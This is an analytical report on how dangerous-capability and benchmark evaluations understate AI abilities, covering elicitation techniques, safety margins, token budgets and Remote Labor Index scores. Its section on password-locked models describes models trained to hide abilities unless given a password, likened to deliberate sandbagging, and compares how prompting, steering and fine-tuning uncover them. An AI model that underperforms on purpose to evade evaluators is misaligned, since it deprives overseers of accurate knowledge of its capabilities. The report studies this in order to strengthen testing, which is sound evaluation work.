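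| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought (getting the model to reason step by step) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
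| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several approaches and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks from 100 candidates | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

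Epoch AI, which took part in the study, summarises the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Both figures are rough, since the body of the same summary gives a range of 5 to 30 and one technique had a one-time cost of about 10%. The costs also exclude the researchers' labour and the extra compute needed for each answer, which the table shows can be large.

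The unit's main weakness is that its value depends on the task as much as on the enhancement. Toolformer gained over 20 on some tests but nothing significant on translation, although it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences to follow instructions, gained more than 3,900 when people judged how well it did so, but nothing on many other language tests.

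The ratio also becomes enormous where extra training barely helps, because C′ becomes enormous too. Minerva, a model that Google trained further on scientific papers, could generate many solutions and submit the most common answer. Its gain, estimated from a fitted curve, was 6 on school-level word problems and 1,200,000 on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these figures implausible. A gain of 20 on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily a bigger improvement than a gain of 5 on another.

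Several other problems probably push the estimates up. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, and researchers may choose tests on which their technique does well. Some of the large models were also trained on too little data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the enhancement look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues checked chain of thought on more recent models, they found smaller gains.

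Readers also cannot multiply the gains together. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several enhancements are used on the same task, but they had too little data to measure the effect. A follow-up for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk assessment, tried to estimate how fast the gains grow over time and also did not have enough data.

Even if the typical gain were 3 instead of 5 to 20, people who can't afford to train a leading model could still improve one well beyond its published score. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound.

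### Models with a planted ability

Nobody knew the upper limit of GPT-4's abilities, so METR could not tell how much it had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows the model's true ability, and researchers can measure how much of it a tester recovers without the password. If a model scores 60% with the password and 20% without it, a method that raises the score to 50% without the password has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

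In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a new type designed to resist elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, but steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the more resistant type's ability. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can do it. But *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different form of steering can match fine-tuning on password-locked models.

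These results give reason to doubt any low score obtained through prompting alone. On the coding task, a team that tried only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that the resistant model could not write certain programs. A score that stays low after fine-tuning is better evidence of a real limit. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model, since they depend on whatever access the developer sells. With enough examples, fine-tuning may also teach a model an ability instead of revealing one it already had.

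Tests with planted abilities only approximate the real problem. In these tests, the hidden skill is intact and extra training has blocked it, whereas an ordinary model may have only part of a skill. This is closer to deliberate sandbagging than to a tester choosing a poor prompt, so the recovery rates may not apply to ordinary models.

Password-locked models are still useful for checking how well a team elicits abilities. In its elicitation guidelines, METR suggests testing the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model and on a familiar one such as GPT-4. A team that misses an ability deliberately hidden in a model has little reason to trust its other low scores.

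### Safety margins

Evaluators deciding whether a model is safe to release must allow for gains that nobody has made yet, so they add a safety margin by treating the model as more capable than its score indicates. In an example protocol, METR (2024) proposes measuring a model's score, adjusting it for what better elicitation or further scaling could add, and comparing the result with a danger threshold. The adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must allow for any fine-tuning that outsiders might do, and one that plans a bigger training run must allow for the bigger model.

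The protocol's example score gives an idea of the size of such adjustments. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the success rates at all seven levels gives L, and the score in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

This early measure differs from METR's later time horizon. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five easiest levels and on none at the other two, so L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. Post-training raised GPT-4's overall score by roughly 25 percentage points. If better elicitation added 25 points at each of the levels where the example model scored 50% and 10%, L would rise by 0.5 and H would double to 3.4 hours. METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe,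 even after a fourfold increase in scale.

Companies have mostly set time limits between assessments instead of measuring how much margin to add to test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of a model after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better measure. It also left a margin in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing, but wrote that estimating such effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Frequent reassessment reduces the margin a developer needs, unless the developer has already published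 the model's weights, which it cannot take back.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise a safety margin. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) requires the margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for abilities the assessment failed to bring out. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which leaves its size to the developer. Signatories must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if further post-training, new tools or more inference compute materially undermine their case that the model is safe.

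METR based its margin for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on what it called an "aggressive extrapolation" of the model's time horizon over the next six months. METR also relied on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation and could not rule out a sharp break in the trend.

All these margins rely heavily on guesswork, and METR's GPT-4 figures show how much the right size depends on the starting point. A margin of 8 points would have covered METR's improvements to the June 2023 version, but a tester who started with the base model would have needed 33 points. METR's elicitation guidelines also ask evaluators to state that they believe their margin is sufficient, and propose later checking the projection against what the model turned out to do. If evaluators made these checks routinely, they could use their past errors to set the next margin.

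### Whether the gap has shrunk

Since METR's experiment, developers have trained their models much more heavily for agent work. Users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but many models now do it by default. If developers do most of the elicitation before release, there should be fewer gains left for outsiders to find.

The best evidence for this view is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR normally runs models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model repeatedly acts and sees the result. In Triframe, an adviser plans before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate them. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, so many people expected them to do much better. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus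 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5.

Neither product had a clear advantage. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary estimate barely changed. Larger token budgets do raise scores on some other benchmarks. METR had also seen no major improvement when it tried the commercial scaffolds in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

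This comparison could still have missed moderate gains. METR tested Codex with GPT-5, not with GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for it. The METR researcher who ran the tests thought GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubted it would more than double the time horizon. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, a doubling equals five ECI points, or about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

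Some of the failures also look easy to fix. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan, or used most of its limited queries in a script that did not print the answers. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discouraged giving up early, could moderately improve the agents.

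The choice of scaffold still seems to matter for individual models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so a tester who used one scaffold for both would probably understate what one of them can do. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter says the general consensus is that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere, and contrasts this with METR's result. Both could be right, because people mostly use Codex interactively and correct it as they go, while METR's agents work alone.

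The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning, the method that worked best on the resistant models with planted abilities, so it does not show how much a well-funded team could gain by training Claude Opus 4.5 further for a narrow purpose that Anthropic had not optimised it for. It does show that two elaborate commercial scaffolds add little to METR's own on long, mostly technical tasks.

The gap has probably shrunk for careful testers who run recent models on software tasks. The difference between Codex and Triframe is hardly relevant to studies that used neither, and for many published papers the gap may even have grown, because recent models lose more performance when testers leave them without tools or turn off their reasoning mode.

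## Seven benchmarks run again with larger computing budgets

Besides choosing a model and a scaffold, a tester has to decide how much computing each attempt may use. METR saw almost no change when it quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, but it tested only one model on one set of tasks. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a broader experiment in which McFadyen and colleagues ran seven benchmarks with larger budgets than testers usually allow. The average gain ranged from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points.

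### How AISI ran the tests

The main experiment compared three generations each of two model families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models attempted up to 100 tasks each from FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the hard part of HealthBench, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One test is a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string in a deliberately flawed system. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and counts how many of 32 steps a model completes.

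Every model made five attempts at each task, and AISI let each attempt run longer in three ways. It set a larger token budget than usual, up to 100 million tokens in the cyber tests. It had the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, so an attempt could continue past the model's context limit. It also let the model keep submitting answers, but told it whether they were right in only one of the main experiment's two versions. A second model ended the attempt if it found three or more equivalent answers in a row.

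To see what each budget buys, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens an attempt had used when it first reached its best score. Call the best score s and that number of tokens κ. The attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

The average of S(t) over all attempts is the cumulative success curve. Suppose a model attempts a task four times. Three attempts succeed, after 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve is at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million. One set of long runs thus gives a score for every smaller budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way with less. The curve never falls, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

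A curve has reached a plateau, by the paper's convention, if it is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. With y for the height of the curve, the rate is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a plateau means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. This standard is demanding because one or two late successes can make a curve count as still rising. Two are enough on TerminalBench, where a model's curve averages 430 attempts in one version of the experiment, and one is enough on FrontierMath, with 60 attempts.

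### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the average gains on the five main benchmarks. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
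| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means the average model solved about 1.4 more of them. The tasks also come from the public part of the benchmark, which may be in newer models' training data.

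TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget hardly changed. McFadyen and colleagues measured it from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens, so the increase to 10 million was only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, had flattened by 16 million tokens, at least with these methods. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, though McFadyen and colleagues also suspect the scaffold and the AI judge that marked the answers.

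AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This seems to contradict the table, since the paper found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The figures differ mainly because the paper starts from the most generous published limits, while the blog post starts from 1 million tokens and so includes the range where scores rise fastest with added tokens.

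The units probably differ as well. AISI does not specify whether its percentages are relative or in points, but the paper's data make points unlikely. The blog gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions over a similar range, but neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam rose that many points in the paper. FrontierMath scores rose only 11.7 points from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens and never fell along the way, so the rise from 1 million can't have been larger. If the 25% gain on software tasks is relative, it equals about 13 points, since the models ended up solving about two-thirds of the tasks.

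For a reader of published scores, 1 million tokens is often the more realistic starting point. TerminalBench limits attempts by time, and its longest limit, 3.3 hours, corresponds to 7.3 million tokens, but its median limit is only 15 minutes. In the paper's list of published set-ups, Anthropic's TerminalBench result for Claude Mythos Preview used a limit of 1 million tokens per task. Of the 61 sources in that list, 42 gave no token limit.

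### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts (reach), how often it solves those tasks (reliability), and how many tokens it needs for them (efficiency). Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six.

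A small budget hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's because newer models make better use of a larger budget. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, older models tended to lose track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly prolonged attempts that had already failed. Models from November 2025 onwards could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

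In the June paper, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose clearly with release date only on the capture-the-flag exercises, where the rank correlation over ten models was 0.94. The correlation was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but with six models a correlation that large arises by chance about 14% of the time. On the other three benchmarks it was weak or close to zero. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

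Models of similar age can also differ widely in how much they gain from more reasoning. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much reasoning several models could do on a set of office-style tasks and measured the share of tasks each model solved in all three attempts. Going from the low to the high setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share by 23.6 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. A ranking at one setting may therefore not hold at another. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, says a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes only if scores reliably level off early as spending rises.

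### Caps and long tasks

A token cap affects long tasks much more than short ones. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any model needed to solve each task with the time it takes a skilled person. The tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. As a budget shrinks, the longest tasks become impossible first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

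The time a task takes a person is only loosely related to the number of tokens a model uses on it. AISI gives the example of a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task that takes millions, which is a much steeper increase than the 18- to 60-fold one its exponents imply. There are also large exceptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each, though any of them would take a person at least eight hours.

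The budget also changes the time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the capture-the-flag exercises, it rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Among models from the previous year, the trend line through the best ones was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. On a logarithmic scale, that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the budget that testers choose.

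The 14-hour estimate should not be taken literally, because it lies beyond the range AISI tested. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight or more. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". By the summer it was fitting horizons at 50 million tokens with a method that allows for attempts cut short by a cap, but the test still contained no harder tasks. The steeper trend has the same weakness, because it depends most on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. A larger budget is almost certain to lengthen the horizon, since the success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, but the size of the increase for the most capable models is uncertain.

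AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare models over time and still have some failures to measure. The resulting trend is a valid measure of how fast models improve at a fixed number of tokens. But it is a poor guide to what someone with more money can do with the models, and it gets worse as tokens become cheaper.

These measurements are also dated, since the newest model in the June paper is from April 2026. In December, AISI reported that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed a harder simulated network called Zero Energy in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

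### Knowing which answer is right

One objection to the experiment is that real users often can't tell a model whether its answer is correct. The objection is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback lets a model keep answering until it is told it is right, although McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that it could not work through the options one by one.

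Feedback mattered less elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded. The gain from larger budgets on FrontierMath was also nearly the same with and without feedback, at 11.9 and 11.4 points. In software and formal mathematics, a program can often provide the feedback anyway by running tests or checking a proof.

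But the version without feedback counted a success if any of the model's answers was right, even though the model was not told which one was. A user would have to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

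Most published tests accept a single answer, and the number of answers allowed matters as much as the budget does. Averaged over both versions, the gain from the first answer to the best one was largest on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points), followed by SWE-Bench Pro (14.4), HealthBench (14.2), TerminalBench (10.4) and FrontierMath (6.4). Readers can't add these gains to those from larger budgets, because more answers take more tokens and the two overlap. Models got 90% of the benefit within three answers, and a few short answers may fit within 16,000 tokens, which could explain why HealthBench gained so little from a larger budget and so much from resubmission.

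A tester can also divide the same budget among separate attempts. Making ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (counting a score above the median as a success). On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the difference was under 3 points, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models benefited less from restarts, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. These figures again apply only if someone can recognise a successful attempt among the ten.

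### Scores pooled across models

The same assumption can produce much larger numbers when testers pool many models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. On average, the best single model on each benchmark answered 82.4% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 210 answers was correct for 95.2% of questions. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%. The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss "82% of model performance", a figure that comes from calculating the percentage cut in errors on each benchmark and averaging the results.

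Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that turning this into a usable system would require a judge that always recognises the correct answer and costs nothing. Producing all 210 answers also cost about 55 times as much as asking the best model once.

A simple calculation shows how little such a score can mean. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, the pooled score was already 100% with one answer from each of the 21 models. If 21 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them was right would be

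1 − 0.75²¹ ≈ 99.8%

A pool of models with no knowledge of science would therefore have scored almost the same. Correct code is much harder to produce by chance, so the pooled coding scores mean more, but a user would still need tests good enough to identify the working program.

Fowler and colleagues also estimate the score of a perfect router, a system that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Suppose two models each have an even chance on a question, and in ten runs one succeeds seven times and the other four. Picking the first after the fact and reporting 70% would overstate the router's score, because either model's true chance is 50%. With more models, it is more likely that at least one gets lucky. After correcting for this bias, they estimate that the perfect router averages 88.8%, which is 6.4 points more than the best single model on each benchmark.

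The corrected figure is a fairer estimate of how much models complement one another, but it is still an upper limit for routers, not a capability floor. A floor would require a router that chooses its model without seeing the results. The figure does suggest that the best single model's score understates what public models can do between them.

### When a larger budget does not help

An attempt that ends at the token cap might still have failed with more tokens. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers from several governments ran two unnamed models on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag tasks. Doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, even though one of the models had hit the lower cap in about 81% of its failed attempts.

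The records of the attempts show why. On a related benchmark, Intercode, that model restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts, and in 29% it repeated an identical action at least three times in a row, so more tokens only led to more repetition. Both models had stopped improving much by the time they reached 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so readers can't check whether they belong to the older generation that AISI also found to level off early. The set-up may have contributed too, because an automated review found internet-access failures in nearly all of Intercode's roughly 40 hard tasks.

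A larger budget can make the final result worse, which a cumulative success curve cannot show. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which an agent builds a model to estimate redshifts, the stretching of light from distant objects. The task is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for predictions worse than always guessing the average. When the agent had little information about the task, a larger budget lowered its mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because it pursued a wrong approach further. When the agent had a description of the interface, a larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38.

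When a long attempt succeeds, the extra tokens did not necessarily cause the success. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their computing budget scored higher. The correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself. But an agent may carry on for longer because its work is going well. AISI's success curves avoid this problem because they count what the same attempts had achieved at each budget.

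### The cost of finding the plateau

Cost gives testers a reason to keep budgets small. A single run of a frontier model on GAIA, the test of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. In its March study, AISI spent an average of about $10, and always less than $60, on each attempt capped at 50 million tokens. At $10 each, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag exercises would cost about $3,550 per model.

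AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Irregular therefore proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for someone who wants value for money, but a tester looking for the most a model can do needs a larger one.

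AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Early evidence on prediction is mixed. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of how far AI research agents would get, using the first 5% to 20% of a run. No forecaster did better than assuming that the agent's best score would stay where it was. Given several runs of each task, however, the forecasting models could partly rank the tasks by how much room for improvement remained, and their rankings were better with eight runs than with two. Small-budget runs may therefore help testers decide which tasks to give a larger budget, but they can't yet replace large-budget runs.

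## The Remote Labor Index: from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan or building a small web game. An AI agent passes a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as a professional's. In results published in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%. The models, budgets and tools all changed between these results, so it is harder to work out what caused the rise than it was for AISI, which isolated the effect of a larger budget by keeping the models and tasks fixed.

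### Projects and judges

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how much paid remote work AI agents could do from start to finish. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and human evaluators to AI developers. Scale AI said freelance work shows most clearly what agents can do on their own, because each project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the index's 240 projects came from these samples.

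The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The whole set is worth $143,991. It leans towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture, whereas earlier benchmarks for agents consisted mostly of programming, research and writing.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with a client, working in a team, doing physical labour or waiting a long time to judge the result. They also left out most writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do. Including the writing jobs would probably have raised the first scores, though work with clients might have lowered them.

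Three people judge each project by comparing the agent's files with the professional's, and the majority decides. They ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work if they had commissioned the job, and they forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The researchers had tried detailed checklists first, but some work met every item and still looked amateurish.

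The judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about as often:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

The researchers' own checks are more useful. They re-examined every success and 50 randomly chosen comparisons, and found no acceptable work that the judges had wrongly rejected. But finding no errors in 50 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8% (with 95% confidence), more than twice the best score. Because the researchers rechecked every success, any remaining mistakes were more likely to be good work marked as failing than the reverse.

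### The first result

Manus, a commercial agent, came first with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, from six for Manus to two for Gemini, so four projects separated first place from last.

Mazeika and colleagues described this as performance "near the floor" and wrote that AI systems were far from capable of doing such varied work on their own. They also compared the agents' work head to head and found steady improvement from older to newer models, even on projects that every agent failed. Other accounts left out this improvement, including *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University blog post that said "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

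That was accurate for the agents in the paper, but the result was already a few months old, since Manus had produced most of its work in June 2025. The agents also had modest resources. An attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and the researchers' computer-use scaffold ended sessions after an hour by default.

Some descriptions of the benchmark's results are out of date. On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the top model scores 15.8%, but the text above the leaderboard is still headed "Absolute Automation is Near Zero". Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an undated page, puts current scores in the "low single-digit percentages".

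### Later scores

The table shows the main results since then. The odds, calculated from the published percentages, are the number of projects passed divided by the number failed.

| Published | Model | Score | Projects passed | Odds | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 0.026 | Manus's own agent, up to $30 per project |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 0.043 | Claude Cowork |
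| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 0.067 | Codex with a critic, $50 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 0.091 | Claude Code with a critic, $50 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 0.19 | Claude Code with a critic, $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 0.22 | Highest effort |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 0.26 | Highest effort |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 0.27 | Highest effort |
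| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 0.70 | High effort |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's initial published score was 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 12 July, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. Its later score of 15.8% suggests that it passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

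Scale's human evaluators judged these results. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human scores for four earlier models. It scored newer models far too high, giving 17.9% instead of 6.3% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% to Opus 4.8, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, which is the kind of work that agents do badly. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed.

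Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The November scores come from the table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table lists effort levels but not the judges, budgets or tools, and refers to the system card for methods. Scale probably did the judging, since it runs the benchmark's human evaluations and 230 of the 240 projects are private.

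### From odds of 0.026 to 0.70

Percentages can make the same rise look enormous or modest. The success rate grew more than sixteenfold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. The odds of success reflect both changes:

0.025 / 0.975 ≈ 0.026

0.413 / 0.587 ≈ 0.70

The odds of success grew by a factor of about 27, or 4.8 doublings. On a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, every doubling of the odds takes the same gain in ability, whether a model starts at 3% or 40%.

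The odds of success doubled every 2.6 months over the year or so between the two publications, or every 3.5 months counting from June 2025, when Manus did most of its work. The overall increase in the odds, a factor of 27, is also uncertain because the lower score is based on only six successes. If the two scores came from independent random samples of similar projects, the 95% confidence interval for that factor would run from about 12 to 64.

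Many different curves pass through both scores, so two scores are too few for a forecast. If the score gained the same number of percentage points over another period of the same length, it would reach 80%. If the odds of success grew by the same factor again, it would reach 95%. If the success rate grew by the same factor again, it would reach 680%, which is impossible. The two scores alone give no reason to prefer the 80% projection to the 95% one.

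Progress was uneven. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 only equalled Manus's 2.5%, and most of the rise to 15.8% came after Opus 4.6. The odds of success implied by the record score doubled about every three months from October 2025 to July 2026, then about every two months until November. The faster doubling could be a real acceleration, or it could come from a change in set-up or one unusually good model.

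### Different models in the same month

In November 2026, the choice of model could change the result by a factor of two. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, one project apart. Fable 5.2's odds of success were 2.6 times those of Opus 5.5, a gap equal to three or four months of progress at the benchmark's average pace.

A careful tester could easily have picked the weaker model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic recommends starting with it for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and reserving Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical tasks. Opus 5.5 also had a slightly higher rating on AA-Briefcase, another test in the same table (1800 to 1785). A study that used only Opus 5.5 would have tested a current, leading model and still measured only half of what public AI could do on these projects.

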